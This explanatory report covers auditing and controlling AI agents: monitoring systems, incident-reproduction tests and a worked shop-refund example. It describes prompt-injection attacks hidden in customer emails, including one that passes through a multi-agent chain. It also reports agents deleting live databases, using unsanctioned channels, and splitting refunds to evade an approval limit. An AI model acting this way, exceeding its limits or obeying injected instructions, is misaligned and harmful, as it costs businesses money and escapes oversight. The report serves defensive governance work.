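An agent can email the wrong customer, make a payment or publish a file before anyone sees an alert. Even a complete audit record does not undo these actions, which can be hard or impossible to reverse.

Suppose an agent starts sending account statements to the wrong customers at 2 a.m., one a minute. Assume that the person or software that checks the traces recognises the problem immediately.

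| Response | Statements sent before the agent stops | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads the traces at 9 a.m. | About 420 | A few minutes of reading |
| A live alert wakes someone, who stops the agent after 30 minutes | About 30 | A disturbed night |
| Software suspends the agent within 35 seconds | 1 | The agent's work stops until somebody restarts it |

Even automatic suspension comes too late to protect the first statement. Protecting it requires a control that acts before the tool call, such as a fixed recipient or human approval.

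In October 2026, Microsoft announced a system that matches its response to the risk an agent poses. Riley describes a score for each agent that rises when its behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the system may limit the agent to reading data and may hold actions with more serious effects until a person approves them. At the highest scores, it isolates or stops the agent. A change in the score also prompts Microsoft's Guardian Agents, which are themselves AI agents, to investigate. They can recommend containment or apply it on their own, but people control the policies and approval rules.

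A gradual response makes sense because a false alarm does less damage if the agent loses only its ability to make changes. But an agent with read access can still show confidential data to the wrong person. The Guardian Agents could also misjudge a run, like any other AI reviewer. This description of the system comes from Microsoft, which sells it, and is not evidence of how well it works in use.

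OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a faster and blunter system that the company built for its own research. It tracks research jobs centrally and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models read the working model's reasoning and actions. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because this software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

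The 35 seconds do not include the time the monitors take to notice a problem. An agent that calls a tool every five seconds could make seven more calls after the decision to stop it. Halting the model would not recall an email that a mail server had already accepted. The figure comes from OpenAI and applies to research jobs, so a company that builds an agent on an OpenAI model still needs its own off switch.

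If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the jobs that depend on it cannot get any model output. In early 2026, the outside check that customers could add to Copilot Studio would, by default, let a tool run if the checking service failed. OpenAI's choice is safer, but it means that a fault in the monitor causes an outage. A company might accept that risk for payments but not for an agent that answers questions about opening hours.

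Automatic suspension works best with a rule that legitimate runs almost never break. OpenAI trains models in an environment without internet access, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a connection. There is no equally clear rule for an office agent that legitimately emails hundreds of strangers.

Besides stopping the agent, the company should cancel its tokens, preserve the traces and search for other runs with the same fault. It should correct the records it can and warn the people affected straight away, without waiting for a full explanation as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

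### Turning incidents into tests

An audit finding is most useful if the company can later check that the same mistake no longer happens. ROGUE-AI, a system by Wang and colleagues, builds tests for this from publicly reported incidents. Its AI agents collected 253 reports and built 108 offline tests covering 96 of the incidents. The system used news stories, company statements and technical disclosures, and had no access to the companies' logs.

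Each test has two versions. One contains the hazard that the report blames, and the matched control is the same except that the hazard is missing. If $h$ is the harm and $H$ is the hazard, the effect of the hazard on a model $M$ is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(H)] - \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(\neg H)].$$

The term $\mathrm{do}(H)$ means the researchers introduced the hazard themselves, and $\neg H$ means they left it out. A positive $\tau_M$ supports the report's explanation.

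In the rebuilt version of the 2025 Replit deletion, the agent has to fix a bug in a demonstration program. The program's automatic tests use the same database as the live site, so an agent that runs them to check its work, as a careful programmer would, wipes 1,206 live records. Current models did so in about half of the sessions. In the control, the tests used a temporary database, and the live records stayed intact in all 15 sessions.

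Across all the tests, agents running on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. The paper's headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 tests. That figure includes 57 tests (53% of the total) that worked with the five current models, 23 that worked only with older or weaker models, and 16 that worked after the system revised the test, for example by giving the agent more steps or restoring a missing product detail.

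The public records often could not support a firm conclusion. ROGUE-AI corrected 76 of the 253 incident records after checking them against better sources, and two conflicted with their sources altogether. Reports rarely included the exact model, its instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. Twelve tests never reproduced the harm, including seven that involved destructive commands or cloud systems. The reports behind those seven described the harmful command but little of what led up to it. A company with full traces would have that information and could build a much more faithful test.

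Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside research and testing, 62 had no attacker. The sample probably overstates the share of accidents, because a deleted database is easier to notice than a quiet theft of data. Still, accidents are common enough that auditors have good reason to look for them as well as for hidden instructions.

The experiments also suggest how to act on an audit finding. In the tests that each model failed most often, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. Wang and colleagues found that repeating the relevant rule in the user's message reduced this only to between 67% and 80%. It worked better to follow each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, though the rate for some other models was as high as 62%. Removing the hazard is safer still, which in the Replit case would mean keeping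 the live database's password away from the agent.

Building a test cost $3.28 on average, and running the whole set on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. At those prices, a company could turn every serious audit finding into a test and rerun it whenever the model, instructions or tools change. The company should keep the matched control, because an agent that refuses every task would pass a test that checks only for harm.

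### When one transaction crosses several platforms

A company can have good traces on every platform and still be unable to follow a single sale across them. Acciarri and Sullivan describe an unnamed technology company with four agents. A Salesforce agent prepared quotes and closed deals, an Oracle agent recorded the revenue, an SAP agent bought outside services to fulfil the contracts, and a Workday agent updated sales commissions. Each agent had suitable permissions on its own platform and passed every access review.

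Together, the agents paid commissions without anyone checking whether the deals still made money. In 87 cases, the commission exceeded the profit left after the cost of outside services. Nobody noticed for nine months, until internal auditors compared the margins by hand. There was no attack, and no single agent broke a rule. The account comes from PwC, which sells advice on such problems. PwC doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the details, but the mechanism is plausible.

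The audit trail is lost when work passes from one system to another. Salesforce might record a sale as deal 3381, Oracle as journal entry 90277 and SAP as purchase order 5514, with nothing to link the three records. An investigator has to match them by customer, amount and time, which is slow and unreliable when a customer places several similar orders in a day.

As with sub-agents, a shared identifier solves this if every platform records it. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend combining the identifier with a central log, so an auditor can search for it and see the whole transaction. For web requests, the Trace Context standard defines a header that carries such an identifier. If a bought platform ignores the header, a company can often put the identifier in a field the platform does keep, such as an order reference.

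The identifier makes a check possible, but someone still has to write it. At the technology company, a simple rule could have held any commission larger than the deal's remaining profit. The rule would need the SAP costs, so it could run only after they arrived.

Identifiers also track only the handoffs that developers planned. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 35 of the agents lacked a key they needed for their task. Eleven of them posted requests for help on a message board that was mentioned in a configuration file but that nobody had told them to use. A company that logs only the official connections between its agents could miss an exchange like this.

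### Privacy, storage and the cost of review

Complete traces contain a lot of personal information. A customer's email might mention an illness, and a year of an employee's requests to an agent could reveal how fast they work or whom they complain about. Staff who think their manager reads every request may go back to personal accounts on consumer tools, where the company has no traces.

A reviewer should also be slow to blame the person behind a suspicious run, because the agent may have acted on its own or on a stranger's instructions. Microsoft cautions customers of its insider-risk software that an alert is not evidence that an employee did something wrong.

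The company can limit the intrusion by storing the text separately from the identifiers, times and tool calls. Most checks can run on the tool calls alone, and a reviewer would have to record a reason for opening the text. The company could also delete the text sooner, but without it nobody can tell whether a hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake caused a problem. It should therefore keep the text for at least as long as it usually takes to discover a problem.

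Storing traces is fairly cheap. If each trace is 200 kilobytes, 50,000 runs a day produce 10 gigabytes daily, or about 1.8 terabytes in six months. Storing that much in basic cloud storage costs less than $100 a month. But services that make logs quickly searchable charge much more, and agents that work with screenshots produce far larger traces.

Reading the traces costs more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The system reads the models' reasoning and passes suspicious cases to an automated investigator. At the same rate, a company that spends $10,000 a month on running its agents would pay another $2,000, plus the wages of people who review the alerts. Monitoring an office agent with a narrow job could probably cost much less, because simple rules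 can clear most of its runs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some logging and monitoring, mainly for high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and safety components in certain regulated products. The wholesaler's address agent would normally fall outside these rules.

The duties depend on an organisation's role. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work.

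| Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Build the system so that it records events automatically (Article 12) | Provider |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer |
| Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release (Article 72) | Provider |
| Monitor the system in use, and suspend it and notify the provider and authorities if it may pose a serious risk (Article 26) | Deployer |

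A company that buys a recruitment agent is usually a deployer, while one that writes its own is both provider and deployer. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk also becomes a provider. This may apply to a company that builds a recruitment agent with a general low-code tool, though few makers are likely to know it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

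For most high-risk systems, the Act specifies what the logs must be useful for, such as identifying risks, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. The six-month retention period is only a minimum. Anthropic took at least six months to find its January incident, so a company that deletes its logs as soon as the Act allows could lose the evidence of an incident before discovering it.

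## One task built three ways, and whether the type of agent predicts the risk

Suppose an online shoe shop wants an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $200. Larger refunds go to staff. The agent needs access to the mailbox, the order records and the payment service, no matter how the shop gets it.

If the shop buys the agent, an administrator gives the vendor a delegated token for each system and enters the $200 limit on a settings page. The vendor chooses the model and keeps the logs.

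In a low-code tool, the customer service manager picks three connectors, writes instructions and adds a step that rejects refunds over $200. An incoming email starts the agent, and no user is there to sign in, so the manager sets it to use maker credentials.

If the shop builds its own agent, two engineers connect an AI lab's model to a refund tool whose code rejects any amount over $200. The agent signs in with a service account.

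All three builds limit each refund but not the total. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome it can cause before another independent decision is needed. If the agent can issue $r$ refunds an hour of up to $c$ dollars each, and nobody stops it for $t$ hours, the most the shop can lose is

$$L = r \times c \times t.$$

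At 60 refunds an hour and \$200 a refund, a fault that lasts from when the office closes at 5 p.m. until 9 a.m. could cost $60 \times 200 \times 16 = \$192{,}000$. A cap of \$5,000 on all refunds in any 24 hours would limit the loss to that amount.

OpenAI also advises putting each limit as close as possible to the effect it limits. For the shop, that means setting the daily cap in the payment service, where it works the same way for all three builds. However, an attacker could use up the $5,000 and leave honest customers waiting until the next day. Below, we assume the shop has not set a cap.

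### A malicious email

A stranger sends a complaint with hidden instructions to refund 30 old orders at $200 each, as gift cards, and email the codes to the stranger. If the agent follows these instructions, the shop loses $6,000.

The best prevention is to allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order. The email could still fool the model, and the shop would then refund customers who weren't owed money, but the stranger would gain nothing. The engineers could write this rule in an afternoon. The manager could add it if the payment connector allows a fixed destination. With a bought agent, the shop depends on the vendor to offer the setting, unless the payment service can block gift cards itself.

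The third-party agent's vendor is best placed to notice the attack, because it may see the same email arrive at several customers. In the low-code tool, an administrator might get an alert if somebody has connected a security product. The homegrown agent raises an alert only if its engineers wrote one, and otherwise the attack goes unnoticed until the finance team finds the 30 gift cards the next morning.

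The shop can stop the loss in all three cases by revoking the agent's access to the payment service. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. If the shop only revokes access, the agent may keep emailing customers to promise refunds it can't pay. If it only stops the agent, the token still works for anyone who has a copy.

The same email could work at every shop that uses the vendor's agent. Low-code agents differ more from each other because their makers choose different tools and instructions. An attack on the homegrown agent would probably affect only one shop.

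### A wrong permission

Now suppose the agent's payment account can issue refunds of up to $5,000 and export the whole customer list. The $200 limit exists only in the agent's settings or code, so anyone who gets around it or steals the token can do much more damage.

Each build could end up with this excessive access for a different reason. The administrator may have accepted everything the vendor asked for, the manager's own login may have those rights, or the engineers may have borrowed the finance team's service account. In each case, the shop made the mistake and can correct it by creating an account with fewer rights. The fault affects only the shop, unless the vendor asks all its customers for the same access.

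Nobody is likely to notice that the agent has too much access, because it still works well. To find out, someone would have to review the payment service's list of accounts, which the shop can do without seeing the agent's code.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the rule of thumb that people should not be able to grant an agent more access than they have themselves. This would stop the engineers from giving an agent the right to issue $5,000 refunds if they don't have it themselves, but not the customer service manager, who has that right and passes it on to an agent that takes requests from strangers. The shop also needs to limit what the agent can do for each person who contacts it.

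The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar hypothetical case. A company adds another firm's scheduling tool to its support agent, gives the tool broad access and never reviews that access. An attacker who takes over the tool can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The weak part came from outside, even though the support agent itself might be homegrown. Checking permissions at every request, instead of once at start-up, would make such an attack much harder.

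### A faulty model update

In the third event, a new version of the model handles a $480 refund by splitting it into three payments of $160. Each payment is under the limit, and the customer is happy. No attacker is involved and the permissions are set correctly, but a person should have approved the refund.

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes a change like this that turned out well, in an agent that Anthropic built to help staff respond to technical emergencies. In November 2025, the company replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an emergency, the agent found the cause before any person had arrived and, for the first time, asked another agent to write a fix. A human still had to review the fix before it went live. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, concludes that companies should restrict what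 an agent can do rather than rely on what they believe today's model can't do.

The homegrown team has the most control over model updates. It can stay on a named version, test the new one with a $480 request, and switch back if the test fails, until the laboratory retires the old version. The manager may be able to choose an older model from a menu. The vendor's customers usually get the new model when the vendor decides, so they rely on the vendor's tests.

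Finance staff could notice the split payments in any of the builds by checking for orders with several refunds. A payment service that requires approval once the refunds on an order exceed a set total would prevent the problem. Without such a rule, the shop that bought its agent can only disconnect it and wait for the vendor to fix it, and the vendor may have sent the same fault to all its customers on the same day. A low-code platform can spread an update just as widely, but the update will cause this harm only in agents that issue refunds. Shops with homegrown agents upgrade at different times, so the first one to find the fault could warn the others.

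### The three kinds compared

| Kind of agent | Typical failure | Main recommended control | Who must act | What the control leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party | One fault at the vendor harms many customers | Outside evaluation of the whole agent, repeated after major changes | Vendor permits the tests; customer asks for the full results | Stolen tokens, changes since the last test, and excessive access granted by the customer |
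| Low-code | A maker chooses an unsafe setting | Guardrails, with limits on what makers can choose | Administrators set the limits; makers add checks and approvals | Attacks that get past a filter, flaws in the platform, and agents without an owner |
| Homegrown | Missing records hide what the agent did and why | Continuous auditing in production | Engineers record full traces; a named person reviews them | Harm done before anyone reads the trace, and flaws in the surrounding software |

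The refund example only partly fits these rows. An agent could be given the wrong permission in any of the three builds, and the shop needs to audit a bought agent's refunds as much as those made by an agent it built itself. The table shows where to look first, but a shop that used only the control in its own row would have missed at least one of the three events.

### Does the type of agent predict the risk?

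Three security companies have taken positions on this question. Zenity divides company AI into five types and argues that controls don't transfer between them. It sensibly points out that a company that writes its own agent needs to check the software libraries it uses, while a Microsoft 365 Copilot customer can't inspect Microsoft's libraries and has to concentrate on settings and data.

Zenity goes too far when it says that the risks of the five types don't overlap. It lists prompt injection as a threat to built-in assistants and low-code agents, and recommends monitoring for it in homegrown ones. In the refund example, a daily cap in the payment service works for every build, while staying on an old model version works mainly for the homegrown agent. Zenity's article, which ends with an offer of a product demonstration, gives no data on what share of controls work across types.

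Obsidian Security's *Embedded Agents vs Custom-Built AI Agents* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that an agent's origin matters less than its "effective access", meaning what it can do through all its accounts, groups and inherited credentials. A settings page might describe the refund agent as read-only even though its connector uses an administrator's login. Obsidian says neither built-in nor custom agents are inherently safer.

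The wrong permission supports this argument, since the excessive access was equally dangerous in all three builds. But Obsidian Security also says that companies have to look for the two kinds in different places, and that its product can block actions as they happen only for Claude and Microsoft Copilot. So where an agent comes from still affects whether a customer can find and stop it. Obsidian also groups low-code agents with finished assistants, so it doesn't test the difference between them. It names no source for its claim that about 90% of agents have too much access.

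Adversa's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) has the most data, with scores for 100 agents in ten classes, such as coding agents and browser agents. It concludes that whether an agent executes tools, and whether it does so in isolation from other systems, predicts risk better than the agent's class or vendor. The paper reports that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variance in "blast radius", its score for how much damage an agent could do after an attacker takes it over.

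The scoring rules make this less surprising than it sounds. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, the tool-execution score covers running code, access to files and exposure of credentials. The same three abilities provide half the weight in the blast-radius score. The other half comes from network access, acting without approval, and access to live infrastructure. If all six parts varied equally and independently, the three shared parts would account for

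$$\frac{0.20^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.15^2}{2(0.20^2) + 4(0.15^2)} = \frac{0.085}{0.17} = 50\%$$

of the variance by arithmetic alone. Adversa AI says it avoids counting anything twice because one score measures how easily an attacker can reach an ability and the other measures the damage it allows. That is a real distinction, but the same assessors are still judging the same abilities. Neelou and colleagues also give no matching percentage for class or vendor, so readers can't check the comparison in their main claim.

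The blast-radius score also measures potential damage, not recorded losses, and it doesn't suit the refund agent well. Suppose the agent can't run code, open files or change infrastructure, has little access to networks or credentials, and never needs approval to act. It would score about 2.4 out of 10 on Adversa's formula, which is low risk, even though it could pay out $192,000 overnight. Isolating the agent wouldn't prevent those payouts, because the payment service would carry out each refund outside the isolated area.

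The question is more useful for finding unnecessary powers. If the engineers gave the same agent a general command tool on a company server, with access to its files, keys and network, the score would rise to about 6.8. The agent would do the same job, but an attacker could take over much more than the refunds. Buyers and administrators should ask about this too, because bought and low-code agents can also run code.

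The type of agent still matters in Adversa's own results. Neelou and colleagues rank coding agents and agents that control a whole computer as the worst protected, and vendors' business-process agents among the best. They describe defences in customer-built workflows as thin, because the platform's vendor can't reach inside them. This partly supports treating low-code agents separately from bought ones. But the sample consists of finished products and agent builders, so it doesn't cover homegrown agents.

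The project describes itself as vendor-neutral and has outside contributors, including people from Cisco and CrowdStrike, but Adversa AI, which sells agent security, leads it. To its credit, the project has published its formulas, so outsiders can find these problems.

The independent evidence is indirect. When Wang and colleagues removed a particular hazard from their incident tests, the same models rarely caused harm. An agent's surroundings therefore matter a great deal, but the researchers didn't compare ways of acquiring an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that vendors of business platforms disclosed less about safety than vendors of chat products, which suggests that the type of product affects what a buyer can find out. Neither study measured how often the three kinds of agent cause harm.

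A direct test of whether the type of agent predicts the risk would be fairly simple. Researchers could build the refund agent in all three ways with the same model and permissions, attack each version, and then repeat the test with different permissions. Telling a 2% attack success rate from a 4% one with reasonable confidence would take about 1,100 independent attempts per build. No public experiment like this seems to exist yet. Until one does, Obsidian's view is the most convincing on how much damage an agent can do, and Zenity's is more useful for deciding who can prevent or repair that damage.

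### What governments and AI developers advise

Official guidance mostly avoids ranking agents by who built them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say risk can vary greatly with an agent's permissions and allowed actions. IMDA lists ten risk factors, counting access to outside systems twice because it affects both the likelihood and the severity of harm. One of the ten is using an agent from an outside provider, which IMDA added in May 2026 because customers may have less visibility and control.

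Clinton assesses agents with four questions, none of which is about who made the agent. They cover the untrusted content an agent reads, the actions it can take and for whom, the damage it could do, and what the company can observe. The refund agent is exposed to the same untrusted content in every build, because any stranger can email the shop. What the company can observe depends heavily on the build, because a vendor's customer sees only what the vendor provides. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's formal audit logs did not include activity in its own Claude Cowork, so customers had to set up a separate stream of records.

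Some advice applies to every agent. The Australian, Singaporean and company guides all recommend narrow access, logs of the agent's actions, human approval for serious or irreversible steps, and a gradual rollout. They also agree that written instructions are not enough. IMDA prefers fixed limits that prevent an agent from calling a forbidden tool. Clinton likewise suggests taking away an agent's ability to delete records if it doesn't need it, and letting an agent that reads untrusted material draft emails but not send them.

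The guides disagree more about when to use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, that rules out the refund agent, which handles money and customers' personal details. Clinton warns that refusing requests drives staff to use agents in secret, and would accept risks that a company can limit and monitor. Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents, so they gain from wider use, while a security agency gets little credit when an agent works well. The shop could reasonably start with an agent that only proposes refunds, then let it pay small refunds automatically once staff have checked a few hundred proposals.

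Dayos, a business automation software company in Singapore's framework, uses a similar system. It sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The same method would work for a bought agent.

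Other advice depends on who built or hosts the agent. OpenAI, much like Microsoft, divides responsibility by who runs each part. Even when a provider runs the agent, the customer decides who can use it, what data it can reach and which actions need approval. The shop neglected these duties when it granted the wrong permission.

The Australian Signals Directorate addresses its advice to developers, vendors and operators. A shop that buys an agent is an operator and can concentrate on deployment and daily use. If it writes the agent, it is also the developer and needs the advice on design and testing. The customer service manager who builds the low-code agent doesn't fit any of these audiences well. The manager is a kind of developer, but much of the advice to developers, such as using cryptographic identities, means nothing to someone who doesn't program.

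IMDA handles this better by distinguishing the company that provides a platform from the one that builds a system on it. The shop is responsible for its low-code agent's design even though another company runs the tool. For bought agents, IMDA recommends asking for disclosures about data handling, narrowly limited access keys and records of tool calls. If the vendor can't provide them, the customer should consider another product, build its own, or keep sensitive data out of the agent's reach. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether bought or built.

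In January 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, asked for advice on securing agents, including ways to restrict and monitor their access, to inform future voluntary guidelines. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report wide agreement that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. The summary reports opinions and does not test any control, but this agreement fits the refund example, where the most useful measures were ordinary payment limits.

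*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August report written for the Australian government, instead distinguishes three situations by who governs the interacting agents. One organisation may control every agent, several may share a set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. An organisation can fix less by itself in each successive situation. The report is a framework, not an experiment, but it handles combined systems better than labels such as "third-party" and "homegrown" do.

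### When one system combines all three

Suppose the shop later divides the job. Its homegrown agent reads emails, decides whether a refund is due, and sends each decision to a low-code workflow that a finance manager built. The workflow then submits a request to a payment vendor's agent, which sends the money.

A customer who is owed $50 sends a complaint with a hidden line saying that finance has approved another $150. The homegrown agent ignores the line and correctly decides on $50, but copies the complaint into a field called "reason", which the workflow passes to the vendor's agent. The vendor's agent treats the text as an instruction because it came from the shop's own system, and pays $200.

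Each party can plausibly blame another. The engineers' agent chose the right amount, the workflow passed on what it received, and the vendor acted on a request from an authorised customer. The simplest fix is for the workflow to send only an order number and an amount, with no free text. The payment service can then check both against the order. The vendor should also fix its agent, but the shop can change its workflow without waiting for that.

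The pharmaceutical company MSD avoids many such handoffs by keeping vendors' agents inside the vendors' own platforms by default, according to a case study that IMDA published. MSD reasons that a vendor will have tested its agent there, but may not have tested actions that cross into other systems. The shop could follow this policy by replacing the vendor's agent with an ordinary payment request. It would lose little, because sending $50 to a known card requires no judgement.

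Combined systems can also fail when every agent does its job. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent, which protects revenue, blocks refunds above a set amount. In the shop, the homegrown agent might promise a customer $180 and the vendor's agent might block the payment. The customer would have a written promise from the shop, and neither team would see an error in its own records. The homegrown agent should confirm a refund only after the payment has gone through.

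A more ordinary problem is that the workflow may resend a request when the vendor's agent takes too long to answer, giving the customer two refunds. Giving each refund a unique number that the payment service accepts only once prevents this. The same number can link the three sets of logs, as with other transactions that cross several platforms.

If the engineers shut down only the homegrown agent, 40 approved refunds may still be waiting in the workflow, and the vendor's agent will still have permission to pay them. The shop should block payments first, then pause the workflow, and then stop the homegrown agent before it promises more refunds. The people on duty need the authority to do all three, even if the parts belong to three different departments.

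In Reid and colleagues' terms, the shop no longer governs the whole system. It can change its own agent and the workflow at any time, but it needs the vendor's cooperation to change the rest. If customers start using their own AI agents to write refund requests, the shop will also face agents it has no contract with. Those agents could try many versions of a complaint until one produced a refund.

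Contracts can divide the costs of a mistake, but the shop needs one person who is responsible for refunds from the first email to the final payment. The head of finance is a better choice than any of the three builders, because finance sees the money leave no matter which part fails. OpenAI recommends practising the response to an incident before giving agents more freedom. The shop could send a complaint from an invented customer, with a hidden instruction in it, through the whole chain and time how long staff take to stop the payment.
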